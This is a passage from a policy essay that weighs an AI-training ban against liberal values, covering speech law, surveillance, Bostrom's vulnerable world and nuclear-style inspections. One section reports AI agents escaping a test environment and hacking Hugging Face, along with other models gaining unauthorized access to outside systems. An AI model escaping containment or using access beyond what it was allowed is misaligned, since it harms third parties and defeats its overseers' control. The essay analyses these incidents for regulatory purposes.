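A government could also temporarily ban large training runs and leave research alone. In the example, training the system within a year on 16 unmonitored chips would become possible after nearly five years at the threefold rate, about three years at the sixfold rate, and less than a year and a half at the sixtyfold rate. A liberal who thinks a few years would be enough to learn how dangerous AI is could reasonably prefer this kind of ban. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might be too short, since nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe.

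Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, is less optimistic that governments could do without research limits. He thinks they would probably need some to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. He is trying to stop progress altogether rather than just prevent one ability, and he warns that nobody knows how many computing operations a dangerous system requires.

His paper describes several ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Chips could spread to too many places to track, or AI could become able to do AI research itself, so that restrictions on human researchers achieved little. Somebody could also train a dangerous system before a ban begins. The system might run on only a few chips, even if training it took 10,000 or more. Proving that every copy had been deleted would be nearly impossible, so governments would have to monitor how people used small clusters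 as well as how they trained new systems. Citizens who had come to rely on AI at work might also refuse to support restrictions.

Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare now, even if they don't yet want a ban. They would track chips, build location trackers into new ones and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. These measures restrict liberty much less than the full agreement would. A liberal may still be uneasy about creating a system of control before anyone has shown that the state should use it. Barnett admits that governments will get no clear sign when they have waited too long, but the same reasoning implies that they would get none if they started too soon.

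### Code and model weights as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials told him that Snuffle was a munition. He sued after they said he would need a licence to export the program, his academic paper about it, or his instructions in English.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code can also control a machine. Fletcher thought this didn't deprive code of constitutional protection, because otherwise the government could claim the power to censor spoken words once computers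 could respond to them.

She also explained that if the state requires a licence before people may speak, it must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review the decision quickly. To suppress the speech, the state must go to court and prove its case there. Under the export rules, an application could wait indefinitely once officials had referred it to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

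The ruling is weaker support for AI researchers than it may seem. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, so it isn't binding precedent. Judge Bright joined the majority but, according to Internet Library, saw merit in the dissenting view that source code often isn't expressive. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* confirmed that the First Amendment protects source code, but let judges consider what the code can do. Under the test in that case, a restriction must, among other things, further an important or substantial government interest. Preventing human extinction is surely such an interest, so a court would probably focus on whether the ban prevents extinction and whether it restricts more speech than necessary.

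These cases matter most for the draft's research rules. A limit on training runs mainly restricts what people do with machines, even if they write code to do it, but rules against publishing or teaching a better training method cover lectures and papers in plain English. Scher and colleagues cite the arms-export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996 as one of their precedents. Bernstein's original challenge was to those rules, and a district court held that they violated the First Amendment. A country that adopted the draft could at least add Fletcher's safeguards, so that a researcher who wanted to publish would get a prompt answer and a hearing in court.

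Model weights, the numbers that an AI system's training adjusts, are harder to classify. No engineer writes them individually, and people can't read a scientific idea from them as they can from source code. By Fletcher's reasoning, weights seem closer to the machine-readable version of a program, which only a computer can use. But a scientist may publish weights so that others can check her results, which is an ordinary part of scientific discussion.

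A state therefore probably has a better case for forbidding the release of dangerous weights than for forbidding a paper about how to produce them. But it would have to act before the release, because a court order against the original publisher achieves very little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

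### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack in a computing environment with no internet access, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. About 1,200 agents were involved, and the swarm that carried out the attack had 700, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Apparently no human had told them to attack a real company.

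The intrusion weakens one liberal argument against regulating AI development, that what a developer does before releasing a system concerns only himself and his employees. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test, and no criminal had misused OpenAI's product. Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other people's systems during testing, and Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Warren compared early preparations to robbers meeting for pizza, but this break-in happened without anyone planning it.

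It is much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. The agents injured nobody and did limited financial damage, which OpenAI could pay for. They were also doing roughly what their developer had asked, with the usual protections switched off. This suggests poor containment at least as much as hostile machines. The writers at LawAI want companies to slow down, yet they say that today's systems are neither willing nor able to disable the power grid of the northeastern United States. By Feinberg's rules, a harm that has already happened several times justifies some restriction, but a fairly modest harm doesn't justify a halt that may last decades.

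Supporters of a ban can answer that the intrusion is a warning about more capable systems. It may be one of the smaller disasters that one of Huemer's readers expected to come first. If developers can't confine the systems they have now, they should be less confident of confining a system that is better at hacking than any human. But we can infer little from the intrusion about how much damage such a system would choose to do.

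The draft agreement might not prevent another intrusion of this kind. It mainly restricts training new systems, and one of the two models behind the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, already exists. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing systems were probably not capable enough to need close monitoring in use, but they warned that monitoring would become harder and more expensive as AI improved. If the systems of 2026 are already dangerous to run, some of the time when a mild ban was possible has passed.

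### Measures milder than a ban

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report serious safety incidents. These laws restrict nobody's research, but they cover very little. Most of the categories apply only after somebody has been hurt or after a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers an AI system that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI thinks OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the intrusion into Hugging Face. Before it considers forbidding anything, a legislature could require companies to report every escape by an AI system, which would add a little paperwork.

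Independent audits go further. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors to check how they manage risks. Connecticut has created a trial scheme with up to five such auditors. But developers usually choose and pay their auditors, so a strict auditor may lose customers to a lenient one. LawAI proposes to correct this with compulsory insurance, since insurers that have to pay for accidents have a reason to want strict checks. That should help with accidents like the one at Hugging Face, though it has the problem Soares identified with insuring against extinction.

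In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match this. Nuclear regulators in the United States similarly keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power station. An evaluator inside the company can watch a system during training and testing, which is when the July intrusion happened. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and it is most likely to want to when an evaluator finds a problem that would cost it money.

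The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates what companies sell and what people do with AI. It bans particular uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. Liberals can accept these bans fairly easily because they protect identifiable people from specific wrongs and leave engineers free to study the same technology for other purposes.

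The AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission can restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The draft agreement's ban on training starts at a tenth of that size, so a company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would break the draft's central rule without reaching the European threshold for extra duties.

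Market restrictions are suited to dangers that arise when customers use a product. They are less useful against a system that escapes from a laboratory. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so someone who fears superintelligence will want the authorities to be able to intervene earlier.

A legislature could combine several of these measures by giving resident inspectors the legal power to stop a training run if specified warning signs appear, such as an attempt by the system to escape. Companies could build whatever they liked until then, and nobody would have to censor research papers. A liberal should prefer this to the draft agreement if the signs are likely to appear in time. Barnett doubts they will, because developers' tests often miss important abilities. If he is right, inspectors might watch a dangerous system throughout its training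 and see nothing that gave them the legal power to stop it.

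## Deciding whether people may be watched to enforce a ban

If people could one day train a dangerous AI system on a single chip, inspectors who visit data centres would never find it. The police would need to know what people were doing at home. Liberal states already watch suspects, usually after a judge agrees there is some reason to suspect them. Watching everybody to find out whom to suspect is a much bigger step. The best-known argument for being ready to take that step comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

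### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His main example is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, without needing scarce uranium or plutonium. No government could confiscate all the metal, glass and batteries. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy one city after another.

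Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features.

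1. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

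Small groups can devastate such a world if a technology is destructive enough and easy enough to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If they could instead use that year to make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter them.

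His remedy for this kind of danger is preventive policing, which means monitoring people closely enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. To show how far this might go, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer to explain or send the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers.

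Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the state could watch everyone on earth for less than 1% of world output. That figure, which comes to about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people, is an assumption about future prices. He adds that savings on ordinary crime might cover the expense.

Bostrom's conclusion is conditional, though critics sometimes write as though he recommends the freedom tag. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only to have found one considerable reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the reasons against these measures, and warns readers not to infer from this that those reasons are weak.

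Bostrom's argument also gives only limited support to watching people to enforce an AI ban. It favours only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as blowing up a city, and many people see nothing wrong with training a large AI model. He also classes a race to build superintelligence as a different kind of vulnerability, in which powerful organizations have strong incentives to do something dangerous. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help much with that, and thinks it might even make conflict between states worse. Mass surveillance would become relevant if small groups could build superintelligence, which Barnett fears will happen if research continues.

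### Is there a right not to be watched?

If people have a moral right to privacy, a freedom tag would appear to violate it continuously. Persson and Savulescu (2022), in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, deny that there is such a right, which they define as a right that other people not acquire information about us that we want to keep to ourselves and a chosen few. They distinguish acquiring information from the means of getting it and the uses people make of it. Breaking into a house to read a diary and blackmailing the diarist are acts, but coming to believe something is not, since people can't help learning what they see in front of them. Because Persson and Savulescu think people have duties only about what they can control, they conclude that nobody can have a duty not to acquire a belief, and so nobody can have a right that others not acquire one.

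They support this with the example of God. Christians believe in a God who knows everything about everyone and is morally perfect. If knowing a person's secrets violated her rights, God would be the worst offender, yet the idea of a morally perfect being who knows everything seems consistent. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, argues that if describing such a being were enough to disprove a right, one could disprove every right in the same way. He adds that if God could choose not to know something, as Persson and Savulescu suppose, a perfectly good God would choose not to know whenever the right to privacy required it. The example would then show only that other concerns can sometimes override the right, which few people dispute.

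Jan Christoph Bublitz offered two counterexamples from ordinary life, a stalker who follows someone and a passer-by who gawks at a woman lying naked and helpless in the street. Persson and Savulescu, in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, reply that the gawker wrongs the woman by exploiting her misfortune, not by learning what she looks like. They say nobody has a right against being followed for a moment, and they don't see how the mere passage of time could create one. But they think the state may make stalking illegal, because a man who follows a woman for weeks probably means to do something she would object to. They compare this to restricting weapons. Merely owning a weapon wrongs nobody, but the owner might use it to violate somebody's rights.

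This comparison supports most of the liberal objection to surveillance. A government that records everybody's life also owns something dangerous, so by the same reasoning the law may forbid it to make the recordings, whether or not there is a moral right to privacy. Denying that right also does little to justify the freedom tag, because the state would have to force people to wear it, and forcing a camera on somebody may violate her rights over her own body.

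The dispute matters more when the watcher doesn't need to touch anybody's body or property. Richards (2013), in *The Dangers of Surveillance*, describes how Target, an American retailer, used purchases such as unscented lotion and magnesium supplements to work out which of its customers were pregnant. The company already had the purchase records and needed only to analyse them. If a government bought such records and made similar inferences about everyone, Persson and Savulescu could object to how it got the information or what it did with it, but they could not object to the government's knowing it, as many people would.

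### What the watcher can do

Richards, an American law professor, thinks people sense that surveillance is bad but seldom say why in terms a court could use. He identifies two harms. People who think they may be watched are less willing to read, discuss and try out unpopular ideas. The watcher also gains power over them. An official who knows everybody's secrets can blackmail a critic of the government, or prosecute him for something officials overlook in everyone else. Richards would therefore prohibit secret domestic surveillance programmes and would not let the government record all internet activity without authorization.

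There is some evidence that surveillance discourages reading. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, which were legal to read, fell by about a fifth after June 2013, when newspapers revealed how much internet data the American government was collecting. But the figures don't show why visits fell, and interest in terrorism might have declined anyway.

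A ban on AI research would need the kind of surveillance that Richards fears most. Police can learn who owns powerful machines by tracking chips, but to enforce a ban on better training methods they would have to find out what engineers read, write and say to one another. *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to Richards, agrees that privacy matters for intellectual development but considers "intellectual privacy" too narrow a guide for policy. It recommends limiting any technology that could make broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible. Such limits would also protect people whose movements the state wants to record, even if it has no interest in their opinions.

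Republicans would object even to a watcher who never misused what he knew. Schneier, in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, reports a lecture in which Nissenbaum, a philosopher, used Pettit's theory to argue that the law should not regulate only how people use data, but also how much they collect. She holds that the collector already has the power to curtail people's freedom, whether he uses it or not. Pettit (2026) helps to explain this worry in *Domination and Subordination*, where he writes that the republican tradition has mainly cared about whether a person is free, rather than whether a particular choice is. A woman whose messages are all in a police archive can make the same choices as before, but if officials may open the archive whenever they like, she depends on their goodwill.

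But a neighbour who could make a plague at home would also dominate her, so republicans can't simply reject surveillance. *A Neo-Republican Theory of Just State Surveillance* accepts that surveillance can serve legitimate ends, and even that private attempts to block it by technical means may be wrong. It proposes a system of legal liability that would give technology companies a reason to side with civil society groups in defending privacy. Hoye and Monaghan, in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, are less hopeful. They argue that the power to watch has outgrown the traditional republican safeguards, and they propose stronger privacy protection and a new counter-power dedicated to checking surveillance.

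### Surveillance and tyranny

A surveillance system meant to prevent one catastrophe might cause another. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a lasting world tyranny would be a global catastrophe, perhaps worse than extinction. Totalitarian states have tended to soften when a leader died and his successors lost faith in the system, and their citizens could see that people in free countries lived better. Better surveillance could help a regime find doubters earlier, and under a world government there would be no free countries for citizens to compare with their own. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

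Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, made a similar case against Bostrom's proposals in 2022. A state that watches everyone to protect humanity must stay in power to do so, which gives it a reason to crush dissent, suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents, and develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. Governments have killed many millions of their own citizens, and no private inventor has killed nearly as many people. Tabarrok also doubts that a government with the power to prevent disasters would use it well, since governments already subsidize harmful things such as fossil fuels. He would rather rely on many people inventing defences, such as cheap vaccines and better masks.

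Bostrom could answer that a technology whose harm vaccines can stop in time isn't a black ball, because it doesn't devastate civilization by default. But nobody can be sure beforehand which technologies those will be, so a frightened government might install the cameras and then discover that a vaccine would have been enough.

Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a bad enough ideology took control of a world government, political progress might end for good. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system operates, and letting each official see only the information he legitimately needs. A well-meant system built carefully in calm times might also keep another government from building a worse one in a panic. Even if surveillance did make tyranny more likely on balance,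 he thinks the protection might be worth that risk.

They also disagree about when to build such a system. Bostrom points out that it would take years to build, while the warning of a new danger might come only hours or days ahead. A state could therefore build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and would carry a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. One reason for the risk is that the government that builds the system can't choose who will control it thirty years later.

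Suppose, using invented figures, that mass surveillance would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 5%. It would lower the risk of devastation by twice as much as it raised the risk of tyranny, so it would be worth having unless tyranny is more than twice as bad as devastation. If it cut the risk of devastation only to 9.2%, it would not be worth having even if tyranny were just a quarter as bad. Whether surveillance is worth having therefore depends heavily on how well the system can identify its targets.

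### Looking for 100 plotters among 330 million people

Suppose 100 of the 330 million people in the United States are planning mass murder. The government scans everyone with a test that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It catches 99 plotters and flags about 330,000 innocent people. Even with a test this accurate, a flagged person has a 99.97% chance of being innocent, because so few people are plotters.

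Bostrom suggests that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Using this test would mean locking up more than 3,300 innocent people for every plotter. The table shows how accurate the test would have to be to reduce that number, assuming it still caught 99 plotters.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Total | For each plotter caught |
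|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 330,000 | 3,333 |
| 1 in 33,000 | 10,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 3.3 million | 100 | 1 |

A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a quick check. If an officer spent ten hours on each of the 330,000 people, the work would keep about 1,650 officers busy for a year. Most liberals could probably accept such checks to stop 99 people who might each kill 100,000. Bostrom also mentions milder measures than prison, such as keeping people under only weak suspicion away from the equipment they would need, or making only people on a list of special concern wear the tag.

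But the government would have to keep scanning people, because somebody may start plotting next week. If it ran the test every day and each day's mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 100 million people at least once within a year. In practice it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but they would be much worse off.

The test also isn't good enough for the danger Bostrom has in mind. If it catches each plotter with 99% probability, the chance that it catches all 100 is only 37%. That might be acceptable if each plotter could destroy a building, but if each could kill billions, the test would probably miss someone able to do so. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, the government would have to catch each one with a probability of about 99.99%. Making the test more sensitive would normally flag more innocent people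 as well. Its accuracy would also be hard to measure beforehand, because there have been few real plotters to try it on.

The false alarms would fall on some groups more than others. A test for people who might make a plague would mostly flag biologists, and perhaps foreigners who write in a language the software handles badly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asked whose liberty security measures were trading for whose security, because a minority may lose most of the liberty while the majority gains most of the safety. Politicians had talked of striking a new balance, as though everyone would give up a little liberty for a little more security.

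Waldron also suspected that some restrictions exist to reassure people rather than protect them. Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance* reports his view that citizens who feel threatened want to see the government do something "striking and unusual". A camera in every home would fit that description. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* reports his view that even if security is a right, those who want to curtail liberty for its sake need far weightier arguments than they usually give. In the example, supporters of the cameras would at least have to explain to the biologists why other people's safety justifies suspecting them so often. Nozick would probably want everyone else to compensate the biologists.

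### When watching becomes cheap

Better AI could greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If the government gave the 330,000 flagged people a second test that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would be left with 98 plotters and about 330 innocent people. Human investigators could easily look into that many. But two tests seldom make unrelated mistakes. Both will flag a novelist who reads about poisons for her next book. The second test would also need new information, such as her private messages or a recording of her home, so the government would often reduce false alarms by intruding further on the people it had already flagged.

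AI would also make it cheaper to watch people who have done nothing wrong. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people in a country of 16 million. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million. A secret police force of that size costs a great deal, and any of its employees may refuse an order or talk to a newspaper. If software analyzes surveillance recordings, a government needs far fewer people to cooperate.

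Surveillance was one issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the American government in early 2026. The Department of Defense wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary called the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. Defence officials said that they had no interest in illegal mass surveillance, and that a private company shouldn't restrict the armed forces' lawful uses of its product.

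Surveillance can be lawful and still very extensive. Anthropic's Dario Amodei pointed out that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A single record usually reveals little. In the past nobody had enough staff to assemble such records into a detailed picture of every citizen's life, but AI could do it automatically. Legislators may have left this legal because it was impractical, and AI could make it practical before they consider whether to permit it.

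The officials still had a point about who should decide. A company that forbids surveillance this year may allow it next year, and a competitor may allow it now. Republican theorists who object to depending on an official's goodwill should also object to depending on Amodei's. They would want the legislature to set the limit and the courts to enforce it.

An AI ban would give governments another reason to buy such data. Someone who trains a forbidden system at home may leave traces in records of chip purchases, electricity use and internet traffic. To find that person, the police might want to analyse everyone's records, which they could then use for other purposes.

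### What courts ask about secret surveillance

The European Court of Human Rights has developed the fullest set of tests for secret surveillance. The tests amount to five questions.

1. Legality: does a public law set out clearly enough whom the state may watch, for what reasons and for how long?
2. Necessity: does the state need this surveillance for a serious purpose, or would something less intrusive do?
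3. Proportionality: is the benefit great enough to justify the intrusion?
4. Independent authorization: does somebody outside the government, preferably a judge, have to approve it?
5. Remedy: can people who suspect that the state is watching them complain to a body with the power to stop it?

Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy, who worked for a Hungarian watchdog organization, challenged a law that let anti-terrorism police secretly search homes, open letters and record electronic messages. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the court held that the law violated the right to private life because it could cover almost anyone, the surveillance was approved by a politician, the justice minister, and people had no effective way to complain. The court said that secret surveillance must be strictly necessary both to protect democratic institutions and to obtain vital intelligence in an individual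 operation. A freedom tag for everybody could hardly meet that standard, because it would not be tied to any individual operation.

The court was more permissive five years later. *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned a British programme that intercepted internet traffic in bulk. The judges held that bulk interception doesn't in itself violate human rights, and they gave states wide discretion to decide whether they need it. They also required safeguards at every stage, beginning with independent approval. Britain's programme failed partly because a minister approved the warrants and the applications didn't specify the kinds of search terms analysts would use. The ruling gives little support to liberals who hope judges will forbid mass surveillance outright. But the programme mainly served foreign intelligence, so the ruling doesn't show that a state may monitor its whole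 population at home in the same way.

American courts start from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. They long held that it doesn't protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they generally needed one. Chief Justice Roberts noted that such tracking is cheaper and easier than having officers follow a suspect. But the court kept its ruling narrow. It expressly left aside data collection for foreign affairs or national security, grounds that a government would probably invoke to enforce an AI ban. It also didn't say whether agencies may buy such data without a warrant.

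Lower courts have since applied the ruling to mass surveillance. In 2020 Baltimore's police used aircraft to photograph about 90% of the city in daylight. People appeared only as dots, but the police could trace a dot's movements back from the scene of a crime. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled 8–7 that the program was unconstitutional, because the police could work out who people were from where they went.

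A person can also show that a search was unlawful and still get no remedy. In a decision published in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the Federal Bureau of Investigation should have obtained a warrant before searching a foreign-intelligence database for the messages of Agron Hasbajrami, an American resident. But she let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

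Other people who challenge surveillance can't get a court to hear their case. Richards criticizes the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), which dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the claimants' belief that the government was watching them was "too speculative". People can hardly prove that they are targets of a secret programme, so he wants courts to treat surveillance itself as a harm. Szabó and Vissy couldn't prove that they were targets either, but the European Court of Human Rights heard their case because the law could affect anyone in Hungary.

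By these tests, some ways of enforcing an AI ban would be much easier to defend than others. A public law that made sellers record who bought their most powerful chips would probably pass. A judge's warrant to search the computer of an engineer whom a colleague had accused of illegal training probably would too. A programme that scanned every computer in the country would be very hard to justify, even with a judge's approval, unless the government could show that nothing milder would work. The government can't easily show this while dangerous training still requires thousands of chips in a building, because inspectors could visit the building instead.

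## Inspecting facilities and materials instead of people

Liberals accept inspection of sites more readily than monitoring of people because it reveals less about private life. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre, for example, learns very little about anybody's personal affairs. Few people own a reactor, a chemical plant or a building full of AI chips. Unlike having a home or private opinions, owning one is a choice, and those who make it can expect inspections. Inspectors also look for something narrow, such as missing plutonium, and can find it without reading private correspondence.

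These advantages have limits. A camera above a pool of nuclear fuel also films the people who work there. A company that built its data centre before the law passed never agreed to inspections. An inspector who enters a building to look for one thing may also notice something unrelated.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its basic method is accounting. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count fuel rods and containers, take their own measurements and compare the results with the operator's records. If a plant started the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg and shipped 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If the inspectors find only 82 kg, 8 kg is missing.

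The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* defines as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. The paper repeats an earlier proposal to cut the figure to roughly 1 kg, because a skilled designer needs less. A lower figure would require much more precise accounting, and even the present one is difficult for a large plant to meet. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, its accounts can't show whether 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, is missing.

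The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, such as video cameras in spent fuel stores and seals on reactor components, according to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and made nearly 3,000 visits, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Seals are especially attractive to liberals because they show only whether someone has opened a container.

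Inspectors can't find undeclared material by checking a country's accounts. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors checked its declared material, and they discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must declare more, including uranium mines and factories that make parts for enrichment plants. Inspectors may visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. By the IAEA's count, 144 states had such protocols in force in June 2025.

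Even this access often leaves doubt about whether a state has undeclared nuclear material. Sada El-Balad, an Egyptian news site, reports the agency's findings for 2025 on 138 states with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking for undeclared material.

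Inspectors also depend on the government to let them in. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That November, the IAEA told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. A year after the attacks, they still couldn't inspect the damaged ones, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that the agency's head then claimed a right of access under an interim peace accord, though an Iranian minister had just denied any plan to grant it. Inspectors would first check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Before the fighting, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and it hadn't told the agency how much survived or where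 it was.

### American law on searching businesses

A country that agrees to inspections must still respect its own citizens' rights. In the United States, three Supreme Court cases largely determine when officials may inspect a business.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant had refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. The US Supreme Court held that the inspector needed one, but that a judge could grant it without reason to suspect a violation in that particular flat. The city only had to choose flats by reasonable standards, such as the age of the building or the time since the last inspection. The court applied similar rules to businesses on the same day.

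In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, as a state law allowed, and found stolen cars. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search because junkyards are one of a few "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. Officials may inspect such businesses without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary, and the law limits them about as well as a warrant would. The case should still worry liberals, because an inspection that was supposed to enforce rules on dismantling vehicles gave the police evidence for an ordinary criminal charge.

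In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city law that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The city could require hotels to keep registers, but it had to give owners a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before it could punish them for refusing. The court said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards), and it declined to add hotels.

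Data centres aren't on this list either. A legislature might persuade judges to add them by licensing large AI training and showing that it is dangerous, but providing for warrants would be safer. Officials could publish how they choose sites, get a warrant when an owner refuses entry, and let the owner contest a demand for records before facing a penalty. An honest operator would lose little under these rules, and an official would find it harder to single out a company whose owner had criticized the government.

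*Camara* concerned a home, so there is also a danger that a government might cite it to justify inspecting every flat in a district for AI chips without suspecting anybody. But the court allowed warrants without individual suspicion partly because housing inspections aren't meant to find evidence of crime. If owning too many chips is a crime, a search for them is meant to find such evidence, so the government should need an ordinary warrant, based on suspicion.

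### Chemical plants

The same conflict arose with the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Many chemicals that can go into weapons also go into pesticides, plastics or ink, so the treaty's inspectors visit private factories. They check that a plant's declarations are accurate and look for signs that it makes anything forbidden. The owner may cover equipment or papers unrelated to the treaty, as long as he convinces the inspectors in some other way that he isn't hiding a violation.

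Congress reconciled these visits with the Fourth Amendment in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. If the owner consents, the inspectors need no warrant. If he refuses a routine visit, the government must get an administrative warrant like those in *Camara* by showing a judge that it chose the plant under the treaty's neutral rules. If another country has accused the plant of a violation, the government must get a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. Congress also barred employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors, so that the visits wouldn't be used to look for unrelated violations, as the junkyard inspection was.

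One weakness of the law as a model is that it lets the president refuse an inspection that he thinks may threaten national security. Other governments can claim the same exception, and they may most want to use it for the sites that most need inspecting.

### Tools for AI

An AI law could borrow from all of these. A register of AI chips would work like Mill's register of poison sales, but would record serial numbers as well as buyers. If it covered only large clusters, it would list companies, universities and government agencies, and hardly any individuals.

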